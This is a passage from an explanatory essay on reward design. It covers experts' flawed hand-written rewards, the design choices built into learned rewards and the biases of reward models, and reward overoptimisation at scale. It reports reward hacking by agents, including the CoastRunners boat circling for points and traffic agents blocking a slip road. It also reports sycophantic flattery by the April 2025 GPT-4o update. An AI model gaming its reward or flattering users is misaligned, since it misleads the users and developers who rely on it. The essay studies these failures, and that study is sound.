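These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Scores averaged over ten training sessions are noisy, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. For example, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers trained 30 more systems with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a difference that is still large but roughly half the original one. Booth and colleagues don't report how well two batches of training in the same set-up agree, which would show how much of the scatter is noise.

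The 5,196 rewards also include many that no designer would write. For example, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] penalises a system that is fed but thirsty as heavily as one that is hungry and thirsty. It scored about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 13,000 at 0.99. The 107 rewards from participants are more realistic, but that sample is too small to rule out weak positive correlations. There is strong evidence that a reward can fail when the learner changes, but weaker evidence on how often this happens with sensible rewards.

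Overfitting a reward to an algorithm matters even to researchers who never deploy anything. Suppose a team tunes a reward using an algorithm with a new component, then removes the component and performance falls. The component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the algorithm with the component.

Independent work supports the basic finding. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm's settings and its reward often depend on each other, so neither can be fully optimised without suitable values for the other. They propose tuning both together, which should produce a reward and an algorithm that work well as a pair. This is a more modest aim than finding a reward that works with many algorithms.

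### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants by email from four American research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. The group included 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher.

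Participants chose the reward's four numbers, a learning algorithm (PPO, A2C or DDQN) and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. While a system trained, they could see the task metric, the return under their own reward and a map of where the system spent its time. They had to train at least three systems and, after 55 minutes, submit their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Everyone received $40, and the researchers promised another $10 to those whose submissions trained the ten best systems. The first 12 participants worked on the six-by-six grid, but many struggled, so the other 18 used the four-by-four grid.

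Participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards each, and 97% of participants shaped the reward although the task didn't need it. When the researchers later tested the 107 rewards with PPO and A2C, shaping didn't help, and the plain metric did best with both algorithms.

To measure overfitting, they looked at the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout. They trained PPO, A2C and DDQN with every reward these people had tried. They counted a person as having overfit if a rejected reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had overfit. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

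This way of counting makes it easy to classify someone as having overfit. Someone who tried four rewards had three rejected ones, and testing them with three algorithms gave nine chances for a rejected reward to beat the chosen one. The threshold of 20,000 steps is also only 2% of the million steps in each training session. When the researchers instead averaged the scores over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfit.

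The definition of overfitting requires that the submitted reward worked better in the participant's own set-up, but neither count measures this. Some of these participants may have simply picked a worse reward. The bonus also depended on training with the algorithm the participant chose, so the reward only needed to work with that algorithm.

### Rewards that describe the wrong task

The other test is more troubling because it does not depend on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which computes the best policy directly from the rules of the task. They counted someone's reward as valid for a given layout if the best policy under that reward scored as well as the best policy under the task metric.

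Food and water can occupy the corners of the grid in 12 ways. In the easier layouts, where they were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 participants (83%) had valid rewards. In the hardest layout, where they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The 16 participants whose rewards failed there (53%) were eight of the 12 people on the large grid and eight of the 18 on the small one.

One participant, P23, used the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which goes wrong even though its ordering looks reasonable. Being both hungry and thirsty scores lowest, being neither scores highest, and being only one scores in between. A simplified calculation for the shortest and longest walks on the small grid, three and nine steps, shows the problem.

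Suppose thirst always comes exactly ten steps after the system leaves the water, instead of at random, and ignore the step it takes to drink. The system walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back:

| Part of the round trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walking out, hungry only | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 7 × 1 = 7 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
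| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × −0.05 = −0.15 | 9 × −0.05 = −0.45 |
| Total | 8.35 in 13 steps | 5.05 in 19 steps |
| Average per step | 0.64 | 0.27 |

A system that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, so it gets 0.5 at every step. When the food is three steps away, the round trip earns more reward. At nine steps, constant drinking earns nearly twice as much as the round trip, and the system never eats. Under these assumptions, the reward stops producing the intended behaviour once the food is five steps away.

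The conclusion is the same without the simplification. If thirst arrives at random, as in the real task, and the system turns back as soon as it is thirsty, the averages become roughly 0.62 and 0.39. Booth and colleagues likewise found that the best policy under P23's reward is to stay hungry but not thirsty when food and water are farthest apart.

Changing one number would fix it. With [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 1], drinking forever earns −0.05 a step, while the long round trip earns slightly more than zero.

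### Scoring situations instead of whole runs

P23's reward scores four situations sensibly, but a learning algorithm adds those scores up over time. A situation that deserves a middling score can therefore yield the highest total if the system can stay in it indefinitely.

Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in their transcripts and grouped the summaries into themes. They found that 83% of participants had judged how good each situation was and turned that judgement into a number. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the system would be in each situation. Participant P25, for example, decided that relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger and chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], a reward under which the best policy is to drink forever.

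Understanding the problem did not always prevent it. During the session, P23 explained that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the system "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23's reward function still gave 0.5 for being in that state.

Drinking is useful in this task only because it lets the system eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that treat a step towards the goal as a goal in itself, and identifies conditions in the environment that make this mistake especially harmful. In Hungry Thirsty, a long walk between water and food is one such condition. The paper also points out that people who give feedback to a learning system often judge how good an action is, not how much immediate reward it deserves. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar short-sightedness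 in people with no expertise, so training in reinforcement learning doesn't seem to prevent it.

Participants may also have had the wrong layout in mind. The notebook placed food and water at random each time someone trained a new system. If all 12 placements were equally likely, one in three put them in opposite corners, and someone who trained four systems had about a 20% chance of never seeing that layout. A designer who saw food and water only in adjacent corners, a short walk apart, could watch P23's reward work perfectly.

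*Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives a similar explanation. It models a designer who accepts a reward if every policy they think it could produce would be satisfactory. The designer may be wrong about the task or the robot's abilities, and may overlook some possible paths. These explanations are compatible, because a designer can easily miss a mistake about how reward accumulates in layouts where the mistake does no harm.

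The two papers disagree on whether the reward can be repaired afterwards. Booth and colleagues see their result as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others. *Expectation Alignment* objects that there may be no single true reward to recover. If a designer mixes up what two switches do, every reward that fits the designer's understanding of the task may lead the real robot to the wrong place.

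### The limits of a small grid and a short session

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task. The task was also tiny, 29 of the 30 participants were students, and nobody had more than an hour. With so few people, the true failure rate among similar participants could plausibly range from about 36% to 70%.

Some of these limits probably made the results look worse than they would be in normal practice. A professional team can spend weeks on a reward, test it in many situations and ask colleagues to check it. People who know reinforcement learning may also have little experience designing rewards, since, as Roy notes, most researchers use rewards that come with a benchmark.

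The format also made mistakes more likely. Participants could only assign a fixed number to each of four situations, so anyone who wanted to encourage drinking had to reward every step without thirst. The safe kind of shaping would give a reward once when thirst ends and subtract the same amount when thirst returns, but participants had no way to specify this.

Other features made the task unusually easy. The reward had only four numbers, the researchers told participants exactly what the goal was, and a graph showed how well each system achieved it. Designers of driving rewards have more terms to balance and no agreed measure of success, so they may make similar mistakes and be less likely to find them. The study is good evidence that trained people make this error readily, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to companies or large projects.

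### Evidence from other studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a new group of experts. The closest follow-ups are the two tests of the alignment score. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues found that practitioners without the score often picked the worse of two Hungry Thirsty rewards. Booth and Knox were among the researchers, so this test is not fully independent.

In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, most of the practitioners without the score also ended up with poor weights. The study supports the claim that people struggle to turn a goal into weights, but it doesn't test trial and error, because the practitioners couldn't train a system between changes.

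By contrast, the older study *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) found that shaping was effective and natural for both expert and non-expert designers when they were asked to use what they knew about a task to speed up learning. The results are compatible. Designers shape rewards because it often works, but a reward that speeds up learning in the situations its designer tests can still describe the wrong task in others.

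### When tuning is legitimate

A designer may be right to tune a reward to one learner. Singh and colleagues argued that the best reward for training need not match the metric, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* defines the problem in the same way. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* goes further by making the learning algorithm an input to reward design. In its framework, a teacher writes a new reward each round to suit what the learner can currently do.

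On this view, overfitting does no harm if the designer will use only one learner, checks the finished policy against a separate metric, and tests it in every kind of situation where it will be used. P23's reward would fail the last condition. An automated search such as Eureka also depends on these checks, because it trains every candidate with the same algorithm.

Tuning can also be legitimate because it teaches designers what they want. A team that watches a simulated taxi brake hard at every junction may realise that it forgot passengers' comfort. Adding a comfort term then corrects the description of the task. Similarly, Booth and colleagues describe the conventional advice as changing a reward only if it turns out to measure the task's outcomes wrongly.

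One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask whether the designer would still want the change if the system could learn perfectly. The designer would still want the comfort term, but not a crash penalty reduced to keep a half-trained car practising, because a perfect learner would not need the reduction.

Booth and colleagues, like Knox, recommend keeping two separate versions of a reward, one that states the task and one used for training. Many designers copy published rewards, and without this separation they can't tell which numbers describe the task and which suited someone else's algorithm.

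## Does learning the reward remove the designer's judgement

A learned reward avoids the mistake that many of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study made, because an algorithm sets the numbers and people only say which behaviour is better. These comparisons can also come from thousands of people instead of a few programmers.

But the designer's choices affect every answer, so asking more people doesn't correct them. A misleading question misleads the ten-thousandth person as much as the first. For a reward learned from comparisons, designers still choose at least these things:

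| Choice | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | Whose preferences count at all |
| The instructions and the question | What people think they are judging |
| Which outputs people compare | Which disagreements can come to light |
| The assumed model of human choice | How the algorithm turns an answer into a reward |
| How to combine conflicting answers | Whether a minority's view affects behaviour |
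| The language model that the reward model starts from | The leanings it has before it sees any preferences |
| The weights of several reward signals | Which signal wins when they conflict |

### Telling wants from mistakes

The assumed model of human choice is the hardest of these to avoid. An algorithm sees only what people do, and people make mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work. Other explanations fit the same behaviour:

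| What the student wants | How the student chooses actions |
|---|---|
| To meet the deadline | Sensibly, but underestimating the work |
| To miss the deadline | In the same way, but aiming for the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |
| To do exactly what they did at each moment | By taking the best action available right now |
| To avoid doing exactly what they did at each moment | By taking the worst action available right now |

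Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour:

policy = p(R)

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces what the person actually does. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward. In the corridor example, watching the expert after somebody built a wall could settle which reward was right, but when the person may also be making mistakes, observing them in more environments might not help.

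Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the student's behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows of the table contain almost nothing else, whereas the one in the first row must also record the size of each error. Human errors are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation in the second row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the reward and the planner.

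Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, given a reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. They also conjectured, and argued at length, that the sensible explanation is more complex.

People often agree about what somebody else wanted and where that person went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone, and that designers have to build some of these into a system that learns rewards. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. A designer who assumed that people usually choose the worse option would infer the opposite reward from the same answers. No designer would assume that, but designers do have to choose between more plausible assumptions.

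### Trying to learn the mistakes

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn how people err instead of relying on a fixed assumption about it. They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One demonstrator planned perfectly. The others included one that saw only nearby rewards, one that underestimated the risk of slipping, and one that gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one. Six of the 12 also chose their actions partly at random.

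A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrators' planning, and the researchers worked backwards through it to find the reward. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent could earn by planning perfectly with the inferred one, averaged over demonstrators:

| Method | Six without randomness | Six with randomness | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
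| Assume random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the errors from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the errors, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the errors with neither kind of help | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume perfect planning, using a standard algorithm instead of the network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the demonstrators' errors beat both fixed assumptions on average, but only when the method was given the true reward for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations or when it assumed that demonstrators were close to perfect. Without either, it failed, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

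Shah and colleagues say that the network's inaccuracy "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. That is fair for the demonstrators without randomness, where the standard algorithm reached 96%. But across all 12 demonstrators, both successful learning methods did better than the standard algorithm. Every demonstrator, though, was a program that made mistakes in the same way on every task, which real people probably don't do.

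### Changing how people answer

Another way to close the gap is to get people to behave as the algorithm assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a delivery game. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50.

Suppose a car starts six moves from the goal. In clip A it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and in clip B it makes three moves towards the goal:

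| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Total | 40 | 44 |
| Loss compared with the best play (44) | 4 | 0 |

The standard assumption, called partial return, is that people compare the rewards during the clips. On these numbers, it predicts that 88% of answers will favour A. An alternative, called regret, is that people compare how much each clip loses through poor decisions, and it predicts that 98% will favour B. If people judge by decisions but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will treat each choice of B as evidence that coins are bad.

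The researchers taught everyone the game's true reward before asking for preferences. They then varied what people saw, how they were trained or what the question was, and compared the answers with those of a control group:

| Change | Intended model | People (changed and control) | Did answers move towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score under the model | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes |
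| | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes |
| Taught people to use the model | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| Taught the model in one game, then asked about another | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | No |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly |
| | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved answers towards the partial return model. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third model. Answers didn't shift significantly towards that model, but they did shift significantly towards the regret model, which the researchers hadn't intended.

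Most of the groups were tiny. The statistical tests also treated each answer as separate evidence, although each person gave dozens, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The effect of showing people the scores is the best supported, but nobody could show them in a real project, where the true reward is unknown.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present steering as a useful tool, and in most comparisons it led to better learned rewards. They could check this because they had told people what to want. In a real project, nobody can easily tell whether a new question helps people express their preferences or changes those preferences. The standard assumption may also describe people poorly. In a second game, regret described untrained people's preferences better than partial return described the preferences of people trained to use it.

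The choice between these two models matters less for single replies from a language model, which involve no long series of decisions to judge. Labellers still have to interpret their instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters applied principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and other studies in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system.

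### How disagreement becomes a score

Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer reply A and 40 prefer reply B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward about 0.41 higher, because ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. A policy that only maximises this reward always gives reply A, so the 40 people who preferred B never get it. If the developer had recruited a group in which 45 of 100 preferred A, the policy would always give reply B.

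Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this kind of training:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

A larger β gives the reward more influence relative to the penalty. With the same 60 to 40 split, the trained model would give reply A this often:

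| β | A and B equally likely at the start | A has a 20% chance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

The developer sets β without input from the labellers. The developer may choose it to keep training stable, but its value also determines how often the model gives the reply that the minority preferred.

### What the starting model contributes

The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading public reward models, each based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores each model gave to possible one-word answers.

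Reward models based on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than Llama-based models did, and ranked words about individual achievement and freedom lower. In one case, the same developer had trained both kinds of model on the same preferences, and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" while the Llama-based model gave its highest to versions of "Freedom". The differences were moderate, since even the Llama-based models had more words about relationships than about individual goals among their ten highest-scoring answers, on average 3.67 to 2.33. For Gemma-based models the averages were 5 and 0.

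The researchers trained their own reward models, changing only the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove the difference between Gemma and Llama, and that many still didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, another family of models. Two reward models from other developers still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have preserved more of the starting model.

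More feedback can therefore reduce this influence, which is a point in favour of learned rewards. But 100,000 comparisons is about 18 times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for each Atari game. One-word answers to abstract questions are also a narrow test and don't show how much the difference matters when a reward model scores a reply about tax or a broken boiler.

### Whose opinions the scores match

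In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with the views of different groups of people, taken partly from American opinion surveys with 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. For each survey question, Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

How well the scores matched people overall depended mainly on the reward model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with language models, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But on the survey questions, the models' rankings of the groups tended to be similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most alike for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The closest matches were with people from the American South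 and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective didn't reliably fix the differences.

Some of this pattern may come from the method. It converts scores of 1 and 0 for two answers into 73% and 27%, and scores of 2 and 0 into 88% and 12%, although both pairs of scores reward the same answer. A reward model with small differences between its scores will therefore look closer to groups whose opinions are evenly divided. The seven models also date from 2023. Still, several developers are unlikely to have all set out to favour the same groups, so learning a reward can replace a deliberate choice with an unnoticed one.

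### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also combine several learned rewards, which brings back the problem of setting weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

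OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented scores for two replies show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9:

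| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 5 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 37.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 |

With both signals unchanged, the flattering reply scores higher once users' ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight. A team that raised the weight in small steps might see no problem until it passed that point.

OpenAI also had to decide which evidence to trust. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

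This is the company's own early explanation, and it includes no weights or separate tests of each change. Changes to memory and more recent training data may also have contributed. The new signal came from ordinary users, a much wider group than programmers or hired labellers, but somebody still had to decide how much it should count. Widening the input seems to have made the behaviour worse in this case.

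### Who writes the principles

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. They can then train it towards those principles, or have another model score replies against a list of criteria. Somebody has to write the principles or criteria in both cases.

OpenAI calls its principles the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. OpenAI also takes public feedback and says it has made many changes in response. Far more people contribute to the Model Spec than the few who usually write a reward function, but the people who approve it all work for OpenAI.

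The principles contain value judgements. For example, the Model Spec says the model should help a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and counts a reply that dwells on the ethics as a violation. A public health doctor might disagree. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model couldn't settle such cases by itself, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make.

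Anyone can read the Model Spec's tobacco rule and object to it. Defenders of hand-written rewards claim the same advantage for a visible weight. But the Model Spec describes the intended behaviour, not the full details of training, so someone who objects to the rule can't see how much reward depends on it. A Reward Report could provide some of that information.

A model that applies the principles also has to interpret them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI acknowledges that this wording could produce different rankings of the same replies, and that the result depends on which model does the ranking. Choosing the grading model is therefore another design decision, like choosing the starting model for a reward model.

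### Asking the public

The same report describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from outside the company. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

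People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score about 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. In one approach, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In another, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response with many more participants.

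The experiment widened the input at one stage, while OpenAI kept control of the others:

- OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the replies, so people could only rank what it showed them.
- Everyone had to be able to read English.
- The work concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and left disagreements among them for future research.
- OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

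OpenAI had reason to keep the final decision, since people judged individual replies without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would help somebody run a mass manipulation campaign. But although it lists legitimacy among its concerns, it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

An earlier exercise gave people more freedom in what they said but was less connected to training. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans chosen to be demographically representative submitted and ranked statements about how to make AI safe for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's report on the exercise, *AI Risk Prioritization*, found that they wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. OpenAI had promised to consider the results and respond, but had not promised to adopt them.

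## Which kind of reward holds up under strong optimisation

A reward that works in a small test can fail when a more capable system trains on it for longer. Suppose a reward function mistakenly gives a high score to one bad reply in every hundred. A system that tries one bad reply will probably score low. A system that tries 500 bad replies and keeps the one with the highest score has a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. Stronger optimisation searches more thoroughly, so it can turn a rare error in the reward into the system's normal behaviour.

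### The boat race

OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

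Google DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. On this view, the boat had the same problem as the bicycle that rode in circles. But the game had no direct reward for progress, so to fix the reward, the researchers would have had to specify what they wanted as well as remove the shaping.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. It also warned that a neural-network reward could have regions of high reward that match no real goal.

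### When more capable agents do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

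| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic restrictions | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
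| Pandemic restrictions | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in four of the five cases where the proxy measured the wrong things or only part of the road, but in only one of the four where a weight was wrong. The table covers only network size, so it doesn't show that designers can be careless about weights. When Pan and colleagues trained agents for longer on the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

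The traffic task that rewards average speed shows how behaviour can change suddenly. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 25 metres per second, so the average speed is 25. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine travel at 30 and the average across all ten cars is 27, even though the tenth driver never reaches their destination. Agents with small networks learned to merge, while those with larger networks learned to stop, so a designer who tested only the small networks would not have seen the problem.

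Agents can exploit a proxy reward even if it usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards on 30 runs from each policy they tested and found a positive correlation in most tasks, including some where agents exploited the proxy. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, so a designer who compares the rewards on early or ordinary behaviour is checking them where they are most likely to agree.

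Watching for unusual behaviour was also unreliable. One automatic detector compared each policy's actions with those of a policy that people already trusted. Given one bad policy and one acceptable one, it rated the bad one as more suspicious 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 53% of the time, little better than guessing, in the task with the blocked slip road.

Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose goal counts as the true one. The agents with larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so avoiding one visit is worth about 4,200 extra units. Many doctors would probably prefer the larger network's policy.

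Pan and colleagues found that a flaw in a reward can stay hidden until the agent becomes capable enough to exploit it. They built the flaws into these rewards on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail.

### How a learned reward fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised hard against a learned reward. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

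They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far behaviour had moved from the starting model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is

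KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score over the starting model. α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull the score back down. The researchers estimated both from the experiments. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it gives:

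| d | Replies to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | About 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 0 |

The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when the peak has passed.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

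Two kinds of error explain the curve. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, picking the reply with the highest score partly selects for high noise. When quality and noise vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real, so a reply that scores 4 points above average is about 2 points better than average. This kind of error shrinks the gain but, in the simple case that Gao and colleagues analysed, never reverses it. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, which occurs on replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

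Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, although the proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the proxy's score at a given distance from that model but not the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

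Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If a developer splits reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. For β = 0.2, d = 2.5 and four stages, that is about 0.7. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, but the result is consistent with the remedy Christiano and colleagues chose for Pong.

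The study probably understates the problem, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Real labels can differ from what people want, as when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

### What later work found

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

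Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more data helps. In a simplified model where the quality of replies follows a normal distribution, they proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

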